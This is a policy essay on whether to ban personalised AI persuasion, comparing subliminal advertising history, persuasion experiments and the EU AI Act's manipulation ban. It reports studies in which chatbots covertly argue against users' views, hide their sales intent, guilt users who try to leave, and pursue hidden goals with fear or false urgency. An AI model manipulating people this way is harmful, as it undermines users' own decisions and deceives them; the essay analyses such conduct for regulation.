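People can also believe that a hidden message has affected them when it hasn't. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested this in 1991 with commercial self-help tapes that supposedly contained subliminal messages to improve memory or self-esteem. They switched the labels on some of the tapes. The tapes did not have the effects their makers claimed, yet more than a third of the participants thought they had improved in the area listed on the label. A regulator who relied on complaints from people who felt manipulated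 could make the same mistake.

Some psychologists, including Matthew Erdelyi of Brooklyn College, think subliminal advertising could still turn out to be useful to advertisers (Ornes, 2008, *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*). The case for precaution may be a little stronger now than it was in 1962, because there is now some experimental evidence of a small effect under particular conditions, whereas Vicary's claims gave regulators almost no evidence.

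### Judas Priest, "RATS" and a murderer in Wichita

The best-known court case was a private claim for damages. In December 1985 two young men in Nevada, Raymond Belknap and James Vance, attempted suicide. Belknap died, and Vance survived with severe injuries. Their families sued the heavy metal band Judas Priest and its record company, alleging that one of the band's songs contained the hidden words "do it".

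The judge, Jerry Carr Whitehead, held that the constitution protected the audible lyrics, so only the alleged hidden messages were at issue, Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?* reported. In 1989 he ruled that the constitution doesn't protect subliminal messages. He reasoned that free speech serves discussion and personal autonomy, and that listeners can't assess or answer a message they don't know about. His reasoning is very close to Alegre's view that some methods of influence bypass the person they are aimed at.

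But Whitehead cleared the band and its record company in August 1990, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990). He concluded that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli could "precipitate conduct of this magnitude", according to a university project page, *The FCC's viewpoint on "subliminal techniques" in radio and TV*. The strongest evidence at the trial showed no effects beyond anxiety, distress or tension.

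The two rulings are consistent. Whitehead could decide whether the law protected the method without knowing whether it worked, but he could not hold a band responsible for a death that its record hadn't caused. A ban on the technique would have removed the question of causation, which is the main reason a regulator would want one. The ban would not have helped the families, who wanted compensation and would still have had to prove that the song caused their loss.

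Silverglate thought the 1989 ruling endangered artists, since painters, musicians and film directors also use effects that the audience doesn't consciously notice. The director of *Mad Max*, for instance, inserted a very brief close-up of a biker's bulging eyes just before a crash. Silverglate accepted that there were persuasive arguments for banning subliminal advertising, but wanted art to keep full protection.

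The FCC's policy came up in the 2000 presidential election. A Republican advert attacked Al Gore's prescription drug plan, and as the word "BUREAUCRATS" appeared, the letters "RATS" briefly filled the screen. The advert had run more than 4,000 times at a reported cost of over $2.5 million. Its creator, Alex Castellanos, called the word a coincidence. Two Democratic senators asked the FCC to investigate. The FCC wrote to 217 television stations to ask whether they had known about the word, and later closed the inquiry without penalising anyone.

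The FCC didn't have to show that the advert had changed any votes, and anyone could find the word by slowing down the tape. The difficulty was holding someone responsible. Silverglate explains that the FCC can punish broadcasters who knew about the message, but it can't punish advertisers. So even a ban that requires no proof of effect can fail because nobody can prove what a company knew. This would be a serious problem where software learns by itself to target sad people.

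According to an account in Time, the FCC also allowed an exception in 1978. It let a television station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas, broadcast a subliminal message urging a murderer to contact the police chief, which he didn't do. Hardly anyone would blame the FCC for this. But if hidden messages violated an absolute right, the hope of catching a murderer could not have justified sending one to everybody watching the news. The FCC treated its prohibition as an ordinary policy that it could set aside for a good enough reason.

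### How far the precedent reaches AI persuasion

The ban on subliminal advertising had almost no downsides because the technique was easy to define, had little legitimate use and was rare. Personalised persuasion by AI, taken as a whole, meets none of these conditions, but a narrower technique, such as timing messages to a person's mood, might meet some of them.

A regulator can define a subliminal flash by how long it lasts or by whether viewers can detect it. But the word "subliminal" came to cover more than flashes. Wilson Bryan Key, a Canadian professor, wrote four books from 1973 onwards claiming that advertisers hid sexual words and images in pictures of things like ice cubes and crackers. To apply his standard, a regulator would have had to search every detail of an advert's pictures for hidden content.

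Personalised persuasion is harder to define usefully than subliminal advertising, because the term covers both recommending a windproof coat to a cyclist and timing a sales pitch to someone's low mood. A rule limited to mood timing would be more precise, but regulators would have no test comparable to counting film frames, because software can respond to signs of sadness without labelling anyone as sad.

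A ban on subliminal adverts takes very little from viewers, who can't learn a price from an advert they don't notice or compare it with a rival's offer. Personalisation, however, often helps people, as the doctor's argument about hill walking did. Even inferring someone's mood has good uses. A health service's chatbot might detect that a user sounds desperate and give her the number of a helpline. A ban limited to selling would still allow this, but Alegre wants her prohibitions to apply in every sphere, so she would need another way to distinguish the chatbot's use of mood from an advertiser's.

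Subliminal advertising was also rare. A few stations tried hidden messages in the 1950s. One in Bangor, Maine, ran them on alternate days for two weeks in 1957, according to *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from the early 1980s. Researchers concluded from a 1994 survey of people who worked in or with advertising that the industry did not use subliminal advertising. That survey comes from Appel, whose publisher represents advertising agencies, but good evidence to the contrary is lacking. Personalised advertising, by contrast, is a large business.

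Nobody outside the companies knows how common mood timing is. If Meta and OpenAI describe their ad systems accurately, a narrow ban on mood timing in sales would cost both companies very little and would be awkward for them to oppose. A ban on all personalised persuasion would cost them a great deal.

However, The Straight Dope suggests that advertisers felt free to denounce subliminal messages because the technique apparently didn't work, which may explain the industry's cooperation in 1958. Shops will probably give up mood timing easily if it also turns out to be useless, but they will have a financial reason to resist a ban if it sells a lot of coats. This is an argument for acting before companies come to depend on a technique, and it holds even if freedom of thought isn't an absolute right.

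But early on, regulators also know least about what they are banning. The law review note *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* argued that courts and legislatures need not wait for "definitive scientific evidence" before banning subliminal messages as a threat to health. The note relied heavily on Key, and said that subliminal messages saturated print advertising and might incite violence. Its argument for precaution was reasonable in form, but there was little or no good evidence for many of the dangers it described.

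## What experiments show about personalised persuasion by AI

A regulator considering a ban on personalised persuasion has much better evidence than the broadcasters who gave up subliminal advertising in 1958. That evidence includes randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people. Most of it concerns how effective a technique is, and it is much less useful for judging whether the technique interferes with anyone's mind.

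### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known early experiments appear in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues. The researchers ran three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used the pages people had liked to infer their extroversion or openness to new experiences, and wrote adverts to suit each type. Adverts that matched the audience's personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than adverts that didn't.

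In a letter to the same journal in 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that nobody had assigned the adverts at random. Matz and her colleagues chose an audience for each advert, but Facebook's software chose which members of that audience saw it, favouring people it predicted would respond. If students click on an advert that shows a party and their parents click on a quieter one, the software will start showing the two adverts to different people. Any difference in sales may then come from who saw each advert, not from how well it matched their personality. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results.

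A retailer wouldn't care much who was right, since it gets the sales either way. The difference is crucial for Alegre, because software that finds people who already want lipstick has not changed what anybody thinks.

### What personal data adds to a chatbot's arguments

Chatbot experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers randomly decide who talks to which chatbot. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi, who later led the e-book experiment, and his colleagues had 820 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In half of the conditions, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age and education.

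When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, their odds of moving towards its view were 81.7 percent higher than if they had debated a human. For instance, if a third of people would have moved towards a human opponent's view, just under half would have moved towards GPT-4's. Without personal data, the odds were 21.3 percent higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

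The 81.7 percent figure combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage GPT-4 had over people without it. Dividing the odds ratio with personal data by the one without (1.817 ÷ 1.213) suggests that the data raised the odds by about half. With only 150 debates in each condition, that estimate is very uncertain.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller effect from a much larger experiment, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive chats lasted nine minutes on average. The best-known commercial models shifted people's ratings by roughly 9 to 12 points more than in a control group.

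The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. The first gave the model the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. The second trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about each person's background and politics. The third used another model, given the same information, to pick the most promising reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

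Smaller experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested an assistant that argued against expert recommendations on everyday tasks. The results suggest that people tend to side with such an assistant over the expert even when it has no information about them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive as "mixed".

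Moods are different from age, politics and stated opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the coat shop. The researchers put virtual reality headsets on 24 people, who each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received readings of the person's heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through.

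When people did not know about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 if it had the readings and 2.33 if it did not. Across the whole experiment, they moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

These differences are large, but 24 people is a very small sample. Only the chatbot that received the readings was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and nobody checked whether its inferences were right. It also asked fewer questions, so it may have persuaded people by sounding more confident. A better comparison would give a second chatbot the same instructions but another person's heartbeat readings.

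None of the experiments, including the one by Wei and colleagues, timed a pitch to a low mood. A judge who wanted evidence equivalent to the Amnesty reports in *Saadi* would not find it in this research. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial.

### Conversation, training and facts

Personal data added little in the largest experiment, so other factors must account for most of the 9 to 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues varied several other factors, which had the following average effects.

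| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Give the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Use ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Tell the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Have a scoring model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Hold a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
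| Use a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The scoring model was much like the one Meta built for its ad text, but it predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion instead of predicting clicks. The researchers trained it on more than 56,000 conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, gained only 0.63 points.

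Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts than when told to use stories or appeal to moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The newer GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

The models' errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly than the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

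Newer models fit this pattern. In a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI, which was told to supply information, still beat them by 4.6 points.

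The researchers then limited the AI to messages as short as a debater's, written at a debater's speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims very closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

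Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled earlier experiments and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. They had few studies, and the results depended heavily on the model, conversation design and subject. Better models and longer conversations probably explain much of the change since then.

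Elections are a harder test because people's views are more fixed. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters roughly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video adverts, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

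Selling seems to depend less on facts. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues also tested a chatbot that listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally. With this chatbot, 26.8 percent of people chose a sponsored book, not significantly more than with a search page. Sponsored books did far better only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, so the chat format by itself had very little effect.

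The persuasive chatbots tailored their pitches, giving personal reasons much more often for sponsored books than for others. But their success was more closely associated with how they treated the rival books, which they hedged with warnings or described blandly in a sentence or two. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the association is only weak evidence of what worked. A ban on personalisation would still allow a shop's chatbot to promote one coat by describing the others without enthusiasm.

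On current evidence, personalised persuasion is not uniquely powerful, which undermines any argument for the ban that assumes it is. Banning it would also leave stronger techniques alone. Alegre can reply that her case rests on interference with the mind, not on how strong a technique is. Giving someone many true and relevant facts interferes with the mind no more than the doctor's argument about hill walking does. If the claims are false, the wrong is deception, and a rule against deception needn't mention personal data.

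However, this reply gives up the more popular, precautionary argument for a ban. That argument needs some reason to fear grave harm, and the less than half a point that personalisation adds is a weak reason. It would have to rely on kinds of personalisation that these experiments barely tested, such as reading moods or drawing on months of private conversation.

### When people use chatbots on their own terms

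Most of these participants took part for money and talked about whatever the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of this second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

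Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift 1 percent of voters and the open conversation would shift 21 percent.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. Even among people who received an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a proper discussion. People in this group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

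This is reassuring about politics but less so about shopping, because a political persuader has to wait for an opening, while the coat shop's customers arrive wanting to talk about coats. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 percent of people still chose a sponsored book. That was well below the 61.2 percent for the chatbot without this instruction, but nearly twice the figure for the search page. Hiding the persuasion weakened it in both experiments, but far less when people had come to choose a product anyway. Labels didn't help much, as 55.5 percent of people chose a sponsored book even when those books were clearly marked and people had been warned in advance.

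Companion chatbots don't need to wait for a particular topic either, because they can try to influence users who are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and then say goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 goodbyes, the companion replied with a tactic such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss.

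The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults in experimental chats. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as an ordinary reply. The ratio is presumably so large because people who get an ordinary reply have little reason to write more. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app.

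This is some of the most useful evidence for Alegre, because each user had just said she meant to stop chatting. If she is still typing ten minutes later, and is angry about it, the chatbot has probably worked against her own decision, which a shift in someone's opinion of housing policy can't show. But the tactic needs no personal data. A companion can tell every user that it will be lonely, so a ban on personalisation would not cover this either.

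There is very little evidence on longer relationships with chatbots. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations, some had a user profile from a questionnaire, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers weren't trying to persuade anyone, and the study covered only five days of use.

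### What a change of opinion leaves open

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest did not move. If a few people are much easier to influence than others, an average can make a serious problem look mild.

The average also doesn't separate persuasion that informs people's judgement from persuasion that bypasses it. Suppose a woman's support for rent controls rises 10 points after a chatbot gives her 37 claims in 15 minutes. She may have learned something, or she may have given up trying to check all the claims, but the experiment would record the same 10-point rise in either case.

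Some evidence suggests that people don't distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones in these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments almost no relationship between how much of what a persuader said was inaccurate and how strongly people felt it had lied to them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. But this doesn't show that the AI bypassed anyone's reason. A sensible person who believes a plausible falsehood has reasoned from bad information, as the alarm salesman's customer did.

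Google DeepMind has tried to measure the method of influence separately from its results, and uses such tests in its safety reports on new models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal of influencing their views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency, and another was given only the goal. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

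In the conversations about policy, 30.3 percent of replies from the first version contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent from the second. The two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds in these conversations, but the first did better on some measures in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, although this may be because the model turned to them when people were already resisting.

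The studies suggest that a regulator could identify manipulative methods without measuring their effects, as a technique ban requires. But a high count of such tactics wouldn't prove that a chatbot influences people. The results varied by subject and country, so a test on British investors may be a poor guide to how Indian patients would respond. The studies also didn't cover highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, which worries campaigners most.

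Another way to learn whether someone's judgement was informed is to tell them what happened and ask again. Salvi and colleagues did this after people had chosen between keeping their e-book and taking a dollar. Once participants learned which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots and by 1.2 points, which could be chance, in the search group. Most people who had first chosen to keep their book chose the same when asked again.

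A researcher could run the same test on the coat shop by telling customers that the shop had waited until they seemed low before offering them the coat, and then offering a refund. If hardly anyone returned the coat, it would be harder to argue that the shop had bypassed their judgement. Many returns would not prove that it had, because some customers might return a coat they liked out of annoyance with the shop.

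The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, and its effect on charitable donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. An AI companion that talks to someone every night could renew the effect before it fades, but even the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues was too short to show what that does over a year.

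Researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm to test whether a chatbot can cause it, so they use low stakes, such as small donations, imaginary supplements and e-books worth a dollar. Experiments are therefore unlikely to prove that AI persuasion ruins people financially, even if it does.

The models tested in these experiments are also older than those now in use, by anything from a few months to more than three years. Wei and colleagues published in November 2026 but used GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2023. The most recent models in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and those in their 2026 experiments were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Velez and colleagues came closest to current models, testing Claude Sonnet 5 and an older DeepSeek model in August and September 2026. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest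 models available to the public in December 2026.

Current models are probably more persuasive in a long conversation than most of those tested, but it is hard to say by how much. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size and less than eight months apart, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because of training changes that OpenAI hasn't described. A company could make a similar change to a shopping assistant at any time, and outside researchers would need months to measure the effect.

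## Precaution or proof of harm: how the two kinds of rule compare

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act already prohibits selling or using some manipulative AI in the EU. The ban looks a lot like what Alegre asked for in 2021, but it is an effects-based rule, so it applies only where a system has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

### The coat shop under Article 5(1)(a)

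The ban took effect in February 2025. The European Commission set out its interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines don't bind judges, but regulators will probably rely on them heavily. They list four conditions, and a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them.

Someone must first put the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The coat shop meets this condition because it uses its chatbot, and the company that supplied the chatbot may be responsible too.

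The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. The Act defines none of these. According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or the situation someone is in. Mood timing fits this description well. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The coat shop isn't a perfect match because it offered a discount, but it also inferred emotions secretly and used them to time its offer. If a company analyses customers' emotions openly to give them better service, the Commission calls that persuasion.

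The Commission says software can meet the "purposefully" condition even when nobody wanted it to manipulate anyone, for instance because its training rewarded manipulative behaviour. This rule could therefore cover a sales system that learns by itself to target sad people, which a ban on attempts would miss. The rule exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions.

The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The distortion has to appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The guidelines always require a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, even though the word "objective" suggests that trying might be enough. The effect needn't have happened yet, but there must be "sufficient indication"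 that it is likely or that the system is capable of it, given existing science and what is known about the system in real life.

Article 5(1)(a) would therefore not apply to the man with the spell, even if he had a chatbot recite it. It also would not apply to an advertiser who used AI to flash images too faint for anyone's brain to register, although the EU's older ban on subliminal advertising could still apply.

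An inspector would struggle to prove this condition against the coat shop, because no published experiment has tested a sales pitch timed to a person's low mood. The small virtual reality study that paired a chatbot with heart and pupil readings wouldn't help her much, because it measured changes of opinion rather than impaired judgement.

The guidelines help the inspector somewhat by borrowing from EU consumer law, under which a regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. If the manipulation is too personalised for the average person to be a useful guide, the inspector can look at what the system is capable of doing to a particular individual.

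Her case almost certainly fails on the last condition, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. An unnecessary coat might cost the customer €150, and people in the EU usually have 14 days to return things they buy online.

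A large number of small losses probably isn't enough to make the case, because the guidelines say that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". If 100,000 customers each waste €40, they lose €4 million between them, but each customer's loss is still small. The inspector would have a stronger case if the chatbot had sold something every week for a year to a customer who was already in debt. The guidelines also give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour.

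The guidelines take a middle position on personalised advertising. Tailoring adverts to people's preferences is "not inherently manipulative", and the Act's preamble says much the same about advertising in general. But the guidelines also describe "personalised manipulation", in which a system uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages that influence them to the point of significant harm. A shop can therefore recommend a windproof coat to a cyclist without breaching Article 5. This approach seems right, and it is more selective than a ban on all personalised persuasion.

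### Is the ban too narrow?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's threshold as high and some of its elements as "highly subjective". It counts the causal link as a fifth condition. In its guidelines, the Commission argues that regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

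The ban in Article 5(1)(b) on exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups is no easier to use to protect most adults. The guidelines confirm that it doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. They say exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a) instead. The inspector then has to prove everything that rule requires.

The harm condition is hardest to meet when a system changes what people think rather than what they do. Suppose a chatbot secretly plays on a woman's fears until she gives up her religion. This may matter to her far more than any purchase, but it's unclear what a regulator would list as the harm, especially if she is content afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that automated profiling for political targeting could also have a significant effect on citizens without causing them significant harm. For Alegre, this is probably the most serious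 criticism of the ban, because she wants the law to protect thought itself, and the Act mostly protects people from the consequences of distorted decisions.

The guidelines also allow a good outcome to justify the method. In one example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort, and it doesn't mention whether users agreed to the subliminal techniques. If subliminal influence violates an absolute right, those benefits can't justify it.

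One defence of the narrow ban is that other laws cover less serious cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling and, as the guidelines point out, has no threshold of significant harm. The inspector would have to show only that the shop's timing was likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. That rule still depends on effects, and the inspector would still want an experiment, but it suits a case about a €150 coat much better than the AI Act does. The directive covers only commerce, so it wouldn't help against a political party that timed its messages to voters' low moods.

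According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's first draft of the ban was narrower, covering only subliminal techniques, and only where the system was intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, and got financial harm included.

### Bans in the same article that need no proof of harm

Article 5(1)(f), by contrast, doesn't require proof that anyone suffered or behaved differently. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason the Act's preamble gives for this ban is that the science behind emotion recognition is doubtful, so the EU prohibited the technique partly because it may not work.

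That precedent helps Alegre less than it seems to, because the reasoning doesn't carry over very well. An employee can lose a promotion because a system wrongly judges that he is sullen, whereas a sales pitch timed to a customer's mood may do no harm if it fails. The ban is also limited to particular places and to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Article 5(1)(f) forbids the coat shop to use a camera to work out whether its staff are sad, but would let it do the same to its customers.

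In July 2026 the EU added a ban on "nudification" systems, which generate realistic nude or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It added a similar ban for child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Under the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without much technical modification. A user breaks the rule only if they use an AI system for the purpose of producing the material. The law doesn't require proof that the person in the picture was distressed, lost a job or even found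 out.

The nudification ban shows that legislators can write an AI ban based on content and consent, although nudification isn't an influence technique, since it does something to the person in the picture without trying to change what she thinks. A rule like the ban's provision on foreseeable results could also apply to sales software. It could cover a company whose system predictably times offers to people's low moods and which has done nothing to prevent this, whether or not anyone there planned it.

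The table shows what an inspector has to establish under each of these rules.

| Rule | An effect on behaviour? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on subliminal advertising | No | No |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Likely effect | No |
| AI Act: manipulation | Likely effect | Significant harm, actual or likely |
| AI Act: inferring emotions at work | No | No |
| AI Act: nudification | No | No |

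However, legislators had plenty of evidence about nudification before they banned it. The amending law's preamble describes a severe risk to victims and potentially lasting psychological harm. *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban because "the evidence is clear", citing how such images silence women. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, complained that lawmakers had rushed the bans through the wrong process.

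Speed limits work the same way. Legislators have already established from evidence that fast driving kills people, so the police can fine a speeding driver who hurt nobody without proving that the driver was dangerous. Alegre would let governments ban a technique without evidence about either the individual case or the technique in general.

The nudification ban doesn't rest on an absolute right either. The preamble presents it in terms of balancing, as a justified and proportionate interference with freedom of expression.

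### The precautionary principle

The usual argument for acting without that general evidence is precaution. In an influential 2005 report, a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science called for action to avoid or reduce "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". The report defines harm as morally unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate consideration of the human rights of the people affected.

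The last of these is the most useful to Alegre, who invokes the precautionary principle in her case for prohibition. A regulator who relied on it wouldn't have to predict that mood timing will ruin anyone. The regulator could say that the shop is exposing its customers to a plausible harm without considering their rights, but would still have to say what the harm is. If the answer is interference with the customers' thoughts, the regulator would again have to ask whether a technique that may not work interferes with anything.

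UNESCO's version also requires a scientific basis for considering the harm plausible. That excludes the spell but probably not mood timing, since people who are tired and unhappy could plausibly shop less carefully. Any measures must be in proportion to the possible harm and chosen after considering the consequences of acting and of doing nothing.

Without that last requirement, the principle would contradict itself, because bans can also do plausible but uncertain harm. For instance, a ban on inferring moods might stop a health service's chatbot from noticing that someone is desperate. A regulator trying to be cautious would then have to both ban the technique, because it might do harm, and allow it, because the ban might do harm.

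Regulators can also apply precaution within an effects-based rule. The Commission's guidelines describe a precautionary approach as "particularly warranted" when children, older people and other vulnerable groups face uncertain but potentially significant harm. A regulator following this advice might accept weaker evidence about a children's toy than about a coat shop. She would still need some evidence, but the two kinds of rule can differ less in practice than their wording suggests.

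### The cost of each mistake

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a cautious regulator should want. Suppose she must either ban or allow a technique that she thinks has probability *p* of being harmful. If she allows it and it is harmful, people lose *H*. If she bans it and it is harmless, people lose *B*, such as the value of purchases that both the shop and the customer would have been happy with. Assume for now that a correct decision causes no loss.

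Allowing the technique then has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and banning it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. A ban is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* is nine times *B*, she should ban the technique once she thinks it is more than 10 percent likely to be harmful. The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1 percent if *H* is 99 times *B*. Two regulators who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the ban if only one of them thinks that exploiting a sad customer is much worse than losing a sale.

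By this calculation, narrow bans are much easier to justify than broad ones. Suppose a ban on mood timing would cost €1 million a year if the technique is harmless, and allowing it would cost €9 million if it is harmful. The ban is justified if the regulator is more than 10 percent sure that the technique is harmful. Now suppose a ban on all personalised persuasion would cost €500 million in useful recommendations and prevent at most €20 million of harm. The regulator would need to be more than 96 percent sure (500 ÷ 520) that personalised persuasion was harmful. These figures are invented, but the pattern is probably right, because a broad ban blocks many harmless messages to stop a few harmful ones.

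The real threshold is probably somewhat higher than the one the formula gives. Some companies will ignore a ban, so it won't prevent all of the harm, and a technique that harms some customers may benefit others.

Alegre would presumably reject this exercise, because it weighs violations of an absolute right against benefits. One way to represent her view is to make *H* infinite. But as *H* grows, *B* / (*B* + *H*) shrinks towards zero, so the regulator should ban anything with any chance of being harmful. For example, recommending a windproof coat might exploit an unusually anxious cyclist's fear of storms. The probability is tiny, but if the loss is infinite, so is the expected loss, and no finite benefit could outweigh it. She would have to ban almost all advertising and most public health campaigns.

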